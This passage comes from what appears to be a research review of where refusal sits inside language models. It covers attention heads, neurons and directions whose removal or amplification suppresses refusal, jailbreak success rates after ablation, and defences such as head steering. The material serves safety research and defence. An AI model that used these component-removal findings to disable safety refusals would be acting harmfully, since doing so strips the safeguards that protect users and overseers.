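Removing the gate changed almost nothing, though with so few replies the true drop could be as large as 15 percentage points. Altering ten heads across several layers ended most refusals. Altering the group of 26 had less effect, so the choice of heads matters as well as the number. Some heads reduce refusal, and altering those can cancel part of the effect.

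Gemma-2-2B was much harder to change. Intervening on all the bands of heads that Frank identified left 29 refusals out of 30, according to an automated count. Later heads in Gemma do depend on the gate, but the model evidently has other ways to produce a refusal.

Single heads also appear to matter less in larger models. Frank compared four pairs of models from the same generation, using the largest effect that directional intervention on any one head produced. The effect is the fall in ℓ, the measure defined above:

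| Model pair | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 | 0.129 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 | 0.016 |

The fall ranges from about a quarter in Qwen3 to more than fifty-fold in Qwen2.5. If the trend is real, an attacker trying to disable refusal by removing heads has to find larger groups of them in larger models. But the decline is not as steady under activation interchange, where the necessity of the best candidate fell in three of the pairs and rose from 1.1 to 3.2 percent in Qwen3.

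The locations are also less certain outside the three models in which Frank ran all four methods. He screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, without the knockout test. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when he used 120 prompts instead of 16.

### Detection heads and refusal heads

Frank worked back from the output to a gate. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) instead looked for components at both ends of the route from detection to refusal, then tested the connection between them. They used 51 pairs of requests that differ by one word, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a model.

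A harmful detection head is one whose attention shifts to the harmful word. Its score is the average, over all pairs, of

(attention from the last token to "bomb") − (attention from the last token to "model")

A head that gives 30 percent of its attention to "bomb" and 5 percent to "model" would score 0.25 on this pair. These heads are mostly in the early and middle layers.

Chu and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the difference between the mean residual-stream activations when the model was writing refusals and when it was writing helpful answers, rather than while it was reading prompts. Refusal heads are the attention heads whose output points most strongly along this direction. They chose "safety neurons" from the MLPs in the same way. An MLP neuron receives input from only one token position, so it cannot detect a harmful word elsewhere in the request, but it can strengthen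 a signal that attention has already brought to its position.

Removing up to 5 percent of heads, starting with the highest-scoring detection heads, sharply reduced the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction. Removing the same number of random heads barely reduced it. Removing safety neurons had an even larger effect than removing detection heads.

Detection heads and refusal heads might still be responding to some shared earlier cause. To rule this out, Chu and colleagues swapped only the output of the detection heads between the two requests in a pair and held everything before them fixed. The table shows how much of the normal difference in refusal-head output this accounted for:

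| Model | Harmless output put into harmful run | Harmful output put into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five models, the refusal heads clearly but only partly depend on the detection heads. When the detection heads carry the harmless signal, the refusal heads keep at least 65 percent of the difference, so information about harm must also reach them another way. In Llama-3-8B, the detection heads are almost unnecessary.

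Chu and colleagues removed 1 percent of the whole circuit, including detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons, and Llama-3-8B lost the most safety of the models tested. Its rate of safe replies to requests with adversarial suffixes fell from 75 to 2 percent, while that of Llama-2-7B fell only from 54 to 40 percent. A safety classifier judged the content of the replies, so the drop is unlikely to reflect only gibberish. Llama-3-8B probably relies heavily on some of the refusal heads or safety neurons without needing the detection heads to activate them, but the experiment doesn't show which ones matter because it removed all three kinds of component together.

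The components respond to harm rather than to difficult or unusual text in general. In Qwen3-4B, the detection-head signal was 0.276 on harmful requests, 0.082 on harmless requests written to look harmful, and 0.019 on mathematics problems. Llama-2-7B and Guanaco-7B gave similar results.

The definition of the refusal direction doesn't distinguish components that help the model decide to refuse from those that help phrase a refusal other components have already made likely. Both kinds can score highly, because refusals differ from helpful answers in tone, length and vocabulary as well as in purpose.

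### Neurons that control the wording of a refusal

Liu and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks found about 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B that control how the model words a refusal but mostly don't control whether it helps with a harmful request.

Their measure is the refusal gap at the first word of the reply:

F = (average score of words like "Sorry") − (average score of words like "Sure")

They ran each harmful prompt twice, once normally and once with the sensitive words slightly garbled, so that the model recognised them less well. Each neuron's importance is a product:

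importance = (how strongly the neuron's output vector favours refusal words) × (change in its activation between the two runs)

A neuron scores highly only if both factors are high. Some neurons point towards refusal words but fire equally in both runs, and others react to the garbling but have no influence on the first word.

The top 50 neurons make up 0.014 percent of the model's 350,208 and lie in the last fifth of its layers. Zeroing them reduced the refusal gap by 64 percent on the 16 prompts that Liu and colleagues used to find them, and by 57 percent on 200 new prompts. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by 0.2 percent.

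They then generated replies to 520 harmful requests. Zeroing the neurons changed the form of about 80 percent of the replies. In 296 cases, the model replaced the standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, often followed by a discussion of the consequences. Another 96 replies became vague or hedged. Only 3 gave harmful help, and those included disclaimers.

A smaller test in the same paper seems to contradict this. Zeroing the same number of neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into replies labeled compliance. But that test used replies of only 60 tokens and had only two categories, refusal and compliance, so it may have counted warnings as compliance. The larger test had a separate category for warnings, so it is better evidence about harm.

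The warnings survived even when Liu and colleagues removed 500 neurons. The researchers suggest that the refusal formula is a thin layer added by safety training, and that the warnings come from knowledge the model acquired earlier and processes in other parts of the network. An attacker who removes the formula would not necessarily get a useful answer.

The importance of each of the 50 neurons varies with the kind of harm. A search using prompts about suicide found a set that overlapped with the general set by 66 percent but did not include the general set's most important neuron. Zeroing the general set made the model refuse 7 of 17 suicide prompts that it had previously answered vaguely, perhaps because some of the general neurons soften the model's phrasing.

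Qwen3-4B is also an unusually clear case. In a comparison across models, zeroing 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 61 percent in Qwen3-4B, by 39 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues think that neurons in Gemma-2-9B carry a safety signal, but that attention cancels it before the model produces its first word.

### How much harm follows when neurons go silent

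Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, removed more neurons from more models. They averaged each neuron's activation at the last token over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the largest difference between the two averages. They excluded neurons that fire strongly on almost any text.

Silencing the selected neurons reduced refusals in all eight chat models tested, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. The refusal rate fell from 87 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86 to 18 percent in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 90 to 58 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. On average, scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about 1 point of the unmodified models' scores.

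The drop in refusal rates greatly overstates how much more harmful the replies became, at least in Llama. Another language model scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, and the scores rose by an average of 31 percent in Qwen but only 6 percent in Llama. The refusal rates came from a keyword classifier, which could easily miss a warning that contains no apology. Much of the drop in Llama may therefore be a change in wording rather than in compliance, as in Qwen3-4B.

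The exact rates may also be unreliable. Herring and colleagues report a refusal rate of 43 percent for the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B in one table and 90 percent in another, on the same benchmark. They attribute the difference to the prompts used to find the neurons, but those prompts should not affect an unmodified model.

Removing a larger or better-chosen set of components can produce harmful answers. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave every component an on-off switch and used gradients to find a small set whose removal makes the model comply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the set contained 3.03 percent of the heads (about 31) and 0.79 percent of the neurons. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.8 to 96.9 percent, according to a classifier that judges content. The model's score on the general knowledge test fell by 5.5 points, so it remained largely usable.

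This shows that a small part of the model is necessary for refusal. Yu and colleagues also argue that a small part is sufficient, because a version of Llama reduced to 0.32 percent of its heads and 1.38 percent of its neurons had an attack success rate of zero. This evidence is weaker, since a model that has lost nearly all its heads and neurons may be unable to give harmful help whether or not its refusal circuit still works.

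### What training does to the circuit

Safety training seems to build refusal largely from parts the base model already has. Herring and colleagues found neurons in the late layers of base models, which have had no chat or safety training, that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about as well as those in chat models. In the examples they give, amplifying or silencing these neurons changed what a base model wrote about but did not make it refuse. Base models refuse little to begin with, so silencing the neurons has less room to lower their refusal rate. It did lower the rate of the largest one, Qwen2.5-72B, from 35 to 21 percent.

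Liu and colleagues compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training. All the changes above their threshold were in the attention weights, and none were in the 50 neurons that control refusal wording. The refusal gap still grew from about 4 to 16. Training may therefore have changed attention so that it sends a stronger signal to existing neurons.

The components involved can also change during training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that refusal circuits already work in base models, a stronger claim than Herring and colleagues make. It also reports that during safety fine-tuning of the Llama-3-8B base model, the circuit's components changed gradually over the first several checkpoints, so a map of the circuit in one version of a model may be out of date for the next.

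The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate good replies. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds a written explanation of why the request is safe or harmful. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to prefer a good reply over a bad one for the same prompt.

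The researchers then used activation patching to measure how much individual heads and MLPs affected refusal. Positive numbers in the table mean a component supports refusal, and negative numbers mean it works against refusal.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One head dominates (−0.33) | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | Mostly MLPs |
| SFT with reasoning | One MLP dominates (+0.90) | Uneven, mostly MLPs | Mostly MLPs, one of them negative (−0.36) |
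| ORPO | Spread over MLPs | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | Mostly MLPs |

MLPs dominate in Qwen3-8B under all three methods. Even under ORPO, where heads had their largest effect, the top head scored 0.19 and the top MLP 0.48. In Llama-3.1-8B, either one head or mostly MLPs dominate, depending on the method. That head works against refusal under all three methods, but less so after training with reasoning (−0.20) or ORPO (−0.15).

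ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate in every model. On one benchmark of direct and disguised harmful requests, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 34.3 percent of the time after SFT, 6.7 percent after SFT with reasoning and 1.2 percent after ORPO. These results don't establish that ORPO's more distributed circuit made the model safer, because the training data also differed. ORPO needed pairs of replies, so Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, and used 20,000 for the other two methods. The data may explain some of the difference in both safety and circuit layout.

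Some of the rankings are also unstable. When the researchers resampled their prompts, the new ranking of components in Gemma-2-9B correlated only weakly with the original after SFT (0.45) and ORPO (0.39). This would be expected if many components have nearly equal effects, but it means we learn little from which few rank highest.

### Why the methods point to different places

Each method selects components by a different property, and components in different parts of the model tend to have that property:

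| What the method measures | What it tends to find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the harmful word | Early and middle heads | Detection heads in Chu and colleagues |
| Influence on later components | Middle heads | The gate in Frank |
| Direct contribution to refusal words | Late heads | L35.H25 in Frank |
| Difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts | Late neurons | The 0.1 percent in Herring and colleagues |
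| Whether removal ends refusal | A mixture of heads and neurons | The masks in Yu and colleagues |

Frank found a gate head in Qwen3-8B, while Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that MLPs dominate refusal in the same architecture. The two results are compatible. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem examined individual components only in the five layers with the largest effects, which tend to be late ones, so they probably never tested layer 17, where Frank's gate head is. They also trained their own version from the base model, whereas Frank studied the released chat model.

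A component can respond strongly to harmful prompts without causing refusal. Activation differences can therefore suggest which components to test, but an intervention is needed to show whether a component affects refusal. Liu and colleagues applied their method to six other behaviours in Qwen3-4B, including the choice of language and the recall of facts. For each behaviour, they found neurons with high importance scores, but removing those neurons had no effect on it.

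The choice of unit also affects the answer. Yu and colleagues repeated their search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with heads alone and with neurons alone:

| Components removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% |

The search over heads alone suggests that heads produce much of the refusal, while the search over neurons alone suggests that neurons produce nearly all of it. These findings can both be true if refusal depends on heads and neurons acting in sequence, because disabling either would then stop it. The neuron search may also have included parts of attention, because Yu and colleagues count any single output of a weight matrix as a neuron.

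These results don't properly test whether the heads and neurons form a chain. Removing heads raises the attack success rate by 59.4 points, removing neurons raises it by 95.3, and removing heads and neurons together raises it by 96.1. The interaction formula from the first section gives I = 96.1 − 59.4 − 95.3 = −58.6, and a negative value is a sign of dependence. But removing neurons alone brings the success rate close to the 100 percent ceiling, which can make I negative by itself. The combined search also chose different sets of heads and neurons from the separate searches. A proper test would remove the same heads and neurons, separately and together, and keep the success rate well below the ceiling.

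## Do some components push against refusal?

Some attention heads make refusal less likely. Removing them makes the model refuse more harmful requests, and amplifying them makes it refuse fewer. Researchers have found such heads in Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and several reasoning models. It is much less certain whether these heads act on the safety heads or only shift the output away from refusal, and some of them may be ordinary instruction-following heads.

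### Two groups of heads in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue whatever text it is given. Safety training counteracts this tendency when the text is harmful, so the researchers expected to find some attention heads that promote continuation and others that promote refusal.

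They first drew up a shortlist with path patching, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on a version of a request that it refuses and on the jailbreak version. Then they copied one head's activation from the jailbreak run into the refusing run. Each head's score compares three sets of next-token probabilities:

score = KL(refusing run ‖ jailbreak run) − KL(refusing run ‖ patched run)

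Under Deng and colleagues' formula, a head that helps the jailbreak succeed gets a lower score than one that does nothing, although they interpret a high score as a sign that the head helps. Suppose the jailbreak shifts the probabilities by 5 units. Patching a head that does nothing leaves the refusing run unchanged, so that head scores 5 − 0 = 5. Patching a head that carries much of the jailbreak's effect might shift the probabilities by 2, so that head would score 5 − 2 = 3. Their interpretation would be correct if the patch went from the refusing run into the jailbreak run, so the description probably contains a mistake.

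The slip has a limited effect because the next step tests the heads directly. In Llama 2, the heads that stood out were mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The researchers zeroed each of the ten top-scoring heads while the model processed jailbreak prompts. Zeroing head 7 in layer 27 raised the attack success rate, so it is a safety head. Zeroing head 17 in layer 13 lowered the rate, so it is a compliance head, which the researchers call a continuation head.

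They then zeroed up to three heads of each kind, and in a separate experiment multiplied the heads' output by five. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the jailbreak succeeded 26 percent of the time in unmodified Llama 2. The rates changed as follows:

| Change | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety heads zeroed | 28% | 33% | 38% |
| Compliance heads zeroed | 22% | 21% | 20% |
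| Random heads zeroed | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Safety heads amplified | 21% | 14% | 16% |
| Compliance heads amplified | 53% | 62% | 63% |

Safety heads and compliance heads have opposite effects, whether the researchers zero or amplify them. Two larger or harder sets of requests gave the same pattern. On AdvBench, which has 520 requests, the rate rose from 16.0 percent to 34.0 percent with three safety heads zeroed and fell to 11.2 percent with three compliance heads zeroed. On MaliciousInstruct, the corresponding rates were 58, 75 and 44 percent. The rise from 14 to 16 percent with a third safety head amplified is a difference of two requests.

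Zeroing the heads is a better guide to what they normally do than amplifying them. Zeroing three compliance heads prevented only 6 of the 26 successful attacks on JailbreakBench, so most of the jailbreak's success does not depend on them. Amplifying the same heads caused 37 more attacks to succeed, but a head at five times its usual strength may affect later layers in ways it never does in normal use. The replies were also only 32 tokens long, which is too short to show whether a model that began to comply would have gone on to refuse.

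The safety heads seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether requests were harmful, using a version of the reply-inversion test from Zhao and colleagues. Zeroing Llama 2's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0 to 51.5 percent, so those heads help it recognise harm. Zeroing Qwen2.5's safety heads changed nothing. Amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1 to 44.6 percent, which suggests that they push the model towards negative words, including "No" where "No" means harmless. But amplifying the heads that much could also simply disrupt the answer.

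### Steering by the difference between the groups

Deng and colleagues turned the two groups into a defence called Head Competition Steering. For every token, the model runs three times: once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the compliance heads amplified. Each run gives every possible next token a raw score, z, and the method combines the scores:

z = z_normal + α(z_safety − z_compliance)

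The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that one token would begin a refusal and another would begin a harmful answer, with these invented scores:

| Run | Refusal token | Harmful token |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 3 |
| Safety heads amplified | 3 | 2.5 |
| Compliance heads amplified | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The unmodified model picks the harmful token. With α = 2, the refusal token scores 2 + 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 5 and the harmful token scores 3 + 2 × (2.5 − 3.5) = 1, so the model refuses. A token that scores the same in both amplified runs keeps its normal score, because the difference is zero.

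Three runs per token are expensive. The researchers therefore also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered replies, a technique called distillation, so that the copy needs only one run. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of requests, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of instruction-following:

| Model and method | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
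|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unmodified | 26% | 58% | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama 2, steered with random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2, steered | 11% | 10% | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama 2, distilled | 9% | 12% | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5, unmodified | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, steered with random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5, steered | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

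Steering lowered Qwen2.5's instruction-following score by 10.9 points. Steering with random heads lowered it by 7.4, so about two-thirds of the loss seems to come from the method of combining runs rather than the choice of heads. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowered the score by 13.3 points. The distilled copy lost only 0.6, so a model can learn to resist this jailbreak without becoming much worse at following instructions.

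The attack success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared values of α on the same two sets of requests that they used for the final results. Raising α from 2 to 4 in Qwen2.5 increased the rate on JailbreakBench from 9 to 18 percent. They also tested the defence only against the jailbreak they had used to find the heads.

### Similar heads in other models

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they reply, appear to have attention heads that push against refusal at the end of the thinking. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, then applied the classifier at each token while the model was thinking about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the thinking, and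 collapsed at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the thinking and the reply begins. Well-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no collapse.

To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues fed each head's output at the point of collapse into the classifier by itself:

head's score = w · (head's output) + b

Here w and b are the classifier's weights. Most heads had little effect, but a few in the deeper layers had strongly negative scores, and the researchers named these refusal suppression heads. Zeroing 3 percent of heads, chosen this way, brought the attack success rate below 10 percent. Unmodified versions of two of the models, which DeepSeek had made by training Llama 8B and Qwen 7B to imitate its R1 reasoning model, had rates between 19 and 38 percent on the same benchmarks.

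The score measures only what a head writes directly along the classifier's direction, so it can miss a head that acts indirectly through later heads, just as output attribution missed Frank's gate. Yin and colleagues also warn that zeroing a head may damage unrelated abilities and that other components may compensate for its loss.

Damage to the model is a particular problem for research on compliance heads. A model that produces nonsense gives no harmful help, so a judge that scores content will record a lower attack success rate, just as it would for a refusal. Yin and colleagues zeroed only small numbers of heads because zeroing more can make the text incoherent. A convincing experiment also has to show that the altered model still answers harmless requests well.

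Another possible way to find compliance heads is to check which text they attend to. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested whether jailbreaks work by diverting attention from the request. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the text that a jailbreak wraps around a request drew attention away from the request to the same extent whether the model complied or refused. A head that attends to the jailbreak text therefore does not necessarily make the jailbreak work.

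Agarwal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Overpower Refusal Rather Than Suppress It*, searched a sparse autoencoder's features for ones that oppose refusal in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Removing 40 such features blocked 65 percent of jailbreaks on the 100 requests used to choose them, but only 38 percent on 50 new requests. Removing them did not disrupt any of the harmless requests. All the jailbreaks used the same template, so the features may be tied to that template more than to compliance in general.

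Redarc Labs, a nonprofit AI safety lab, makes a bolder claim in a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pledge money to projects. Using activation patching on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the lab found "refusal heads" and "compliance heads" that it describes as being in a tug-of-war. The strongest head of each kind is in layer 25. According to the proposal, this opposition is exploited both by a jailbreak that uses gradients to choose its text and by one that escalates over a conversation. The lab also built a defence on these heads, which a later section compares with others.

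The proposal omits most of the details needed to judge the finding. It does not identify the heads within layer 25, the size of their effects or the number of prompts the lab used. Without the head numbers, readers cannot check whether these are the heads that Deng and colleagues found in the same model. The proposal also does not report how much the defence reduces general ability or how well it works against an adaptive attack. It states that the defence never misfired on harmless prompts, but lists false-positive tests as unfinished work.

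The lab says it found the same kind of circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no sign of one there. Zeroing each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn did not change the refusal rate. Removing whole attention layers in sequence reduced the rate to zero, but the replies were gibberish.

This is evidence against a single indispensable safety head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it provides little information about compliance heads. The model already refused every request in the test, so removing a compliance head could not have raised the refusal rate. Researchers can detect compliance heads only with requests the model sometimes accepts, which is why most of these studies look for them during jailbreaks.

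### Whether the two groups interact

Two groups of heads can have opposite effects without either changing what the other does. To test whether one group changes the other, researchers have to intervene on both together and apply the interaction test from the first section. Deng and colleagues did not do this, because their steering method amplifies each group in a separate run and combines only the final scores.

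Their results do allow some predictions. On JailbreakBench, zeroing three safety heads raised the attack success rate from 26 to 38 percent, and zeroing three compliance heads lowered it to 20 percent. The rate after zeroing all six would depend on how the groups are related:

| Relation between the groups | Predicted rate, all six zeroed | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| Each adds to the output independently | 32% | 0 |
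| Compliance heads work only by weakening safety heads | 38% | +6 |
| Safety heads work only by weakening compliance heads | 20% | −12 |

In the middle case, compliance heads have nothing left to weaken once the safety heads are gone, so zeroing them too makes no difference. The last case is the reverse. The predictions differ by only 6 to 18 requests out of 100, so telling the cases apart would require more requests or a smoother measure than success or failure.

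The order of layers limits which heads can affect each other. In Llama 2, the compliance head in layer 13 runs before the safety head in layer 27, so it could weaken the safety head's signal, but the safety head cannot affect it until the model has produced a token and begun the next. Two heads in the same layer, like the strongest pair that Redarc Labs reports, cannot affect each other within one pass because they read the same input and run in parallel. Any apparent opposition between them must come from their outputs cancelling in the residual stream or from later layers that read the sum.

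One study did intervene on both sides at once, with directions in place of heads. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a "compliant persona" by comparing activations when the model was told to be compliant with activations when it was told to be the opposite. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the persona direction is far from being the refusal direction reversed. Steering had these effects on refusal of 313 harmful requests:

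| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal added in an earlier layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added in a later layer | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed in the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, random direction removed | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona acts as a gate in the late layers, controlling whether the signal reaches the output. In support of this, a stronger refusal signal helped a good deal when it was added after the persona vector, but not when it was added before.

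Their preferred evidence is that refusal recovered almost completely when they removed the persona direction, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the 96.8 percent row, they removed the direction in the same layer where they had just added it. This mostly undoes the intervention, so refusal was bound to return. Removing the direction two layers later restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9 percent, but that too subtracts a vector that the residual stream had carried forward.

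Persona steering also did more than switch off refusal. In Llama, 56 percent of the steered replies were incoherent or only partly harmful, and 42 percent counted as compliance. Adding refusal in an earlier layer raised apparent compliance to 96 percent, but the success rate was only 0.8 percent according to a judge of harmful content. Some of these replies were probably neither refusals nor useful answers. The experiment shows that a strong artificial push towards compliance can override refusal, but it does not show that any component of the unmodified model produces such a push.

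### Safety components or ordinary instruction-following

Compliance heads are named for the effect of removing them, which is that the model becomes more likely to refuse harmful requests. Their usual function might have nothing to do with safety. Any head that helps the model follow instructions will also make it more likely to answer a harmful request, so removing that head will make refusal more likely.

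The steering results from Deng and colleagues offer a rough check on whether the compliance heads are general instruction-following heads. Their method counteracts the compliance heads, so if those heads are needed for following instructions, it should harm instruction-following more than the random version does. It did so by 3.5 points in Qwen2.5, but in Llama 2 it did 1 point less harm than the random version. The results give no consistent sign that the heads have this general role in the two models, though the comparison is indirect because the method also amplifies safety heads.

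Multiple-choice questions provide a clearer case. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The models refused some of the questions when they were open-ended, but almost never when they came with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter. The instruction, rather than the options, caused the change. On questions that Llama mostly refused in open form, the instruction lowered the probability of a refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. When the options came with only a sentence describing the task, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52.

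The researchers then found the ten heads in Llama that contribute most to the scores of the letters A, B, C and D. These heads select answers to multiple-choice questions, whether or not the subject is dangerous. Zeroing them lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of the refusal word from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Zeroing random heads in the same layers changed almost nothing. The answer-letter heads therefore behave like weak compliance heads.

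Even here, "suppression" may be the wrong word, because the heads may raise the scores of the answer letters without weakening the refusal signal. Next-token probabilities add up to 1, so anything that lowers those scores makes every other word more likely, including the first word of a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues did find a weaker refusal signal in the multiple-choice format: the cosine between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was about 0.04, against 0.11 to 0.12 for the same questions in open form. But they measured this in layer 11, and the answer-letter heads are in layers 24 to 31, too late to have caused it.

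The instruction therefore seems to act on refusal in two places in Llama. Something in the early layers keeps the refusal signal low, and the late heads then favour an answer letter. In Qwen3-8B, the instruction affected the replies in the same way, but zeroing the answer-letter heads did not restore refusal.

Instructions can lower refusal even when they have nothing to do with harm or exams. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests reduced refusal across several model types and sizes. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering with a refusal vector computed from prompts without such instructions was not enough to restore refusal, but steering with vectors related to instructions, and not to refusal, did restore it. This suggests that processing instructions is part of what opposes refusal, and that a refusal direction found on plain requests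 may not transfer to requests with extra instructions.

Harm detection can in turn interfere with ordinary question-answering. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe this effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model, in a preliminary research note in *Circuits Updates*. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they wrote. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance.

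The model had not lost track of the truth. A feature that marks correct answers still responded more strongly to the correct option in 93 percent of cases. The problem arose in the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer forward. In such a head, attention to an option depends on how well a query, from the position where the model needs an answer, matches a key at the option. The match is a sum of contributions from pairs of features:

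- A "correct answer" feature in the key and a "need an answer" feature in the query raise attention to the option.
- A "harm detection" feature in the key and a "refuse and redirect" feature in the query lower it.

In an invented example, the correct option scores 3 and the wrong one scores 1 without the harmful statement, so the head attends mostly to the correct option. With the statement, the harm features subtract 2.5 from the correct option's score and 0.2 from the wrong one's. The scores become 0.5 and 0.8, so the head attends slightly more to the wrong option.

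Weakening the single "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably help, perhaps because the model detects harm in many layers and the researchers suppressed only part of the signal. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent, as expected from the sum, because that option then loses attention too.

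This is better evidence of interaction than contrary effects alone, because Goel and colleagues measured how the two features combine inside the heads. The contribution from harm detection and "refuse and redirect" was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. But the competition is between a safety signal and an ordinary task signal within the same head, not between a safety head and a compliance head. The head itself does not consistently promote either refusal or compliance. The experiment did not include a jailbreak, so it does not show whether an attacker could make the task signal override the safety signal.

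A more direct way to test what a compliance head does is to transfer its output between prompts that call for different behaviour. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, designed such a test for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model should act out a scenario or analyse it, then move the output of selected heads from one prompt to the other. If the model begins to act where it was asked to analyse, the heads carry the instruction to play a role. The same test would work for other compliance heads on harmless requests. If transferring a head's output changed how the model followed instructions about a recipe, the head would be part of the ordinary instruction-following that a jailbreak exploits, and a defence that suppressed it would also make the model worse at harmless tasks such as recipes.

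## Do other components take over when one is removed?

When researchers remove one component of a language model, later components often change their output and restore part of the lost effect. This is called self-repair, or the hydra effect. Most of the evidence comes from tasks such as recalling facts and names. A few experiments suggest that refusal also has backup components, but they give little reason to think these backups would stop a white-box attacker.

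### Where the idea came from

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that test factual recall. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every other layer added to the score of the model's top answer. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more than usual. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

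An earlier hypothesis was that other components take over because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows the effect, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when components fail, but the cause is still unknown.

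Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They defined it as

self-repair = (change in the correct word's score) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution.

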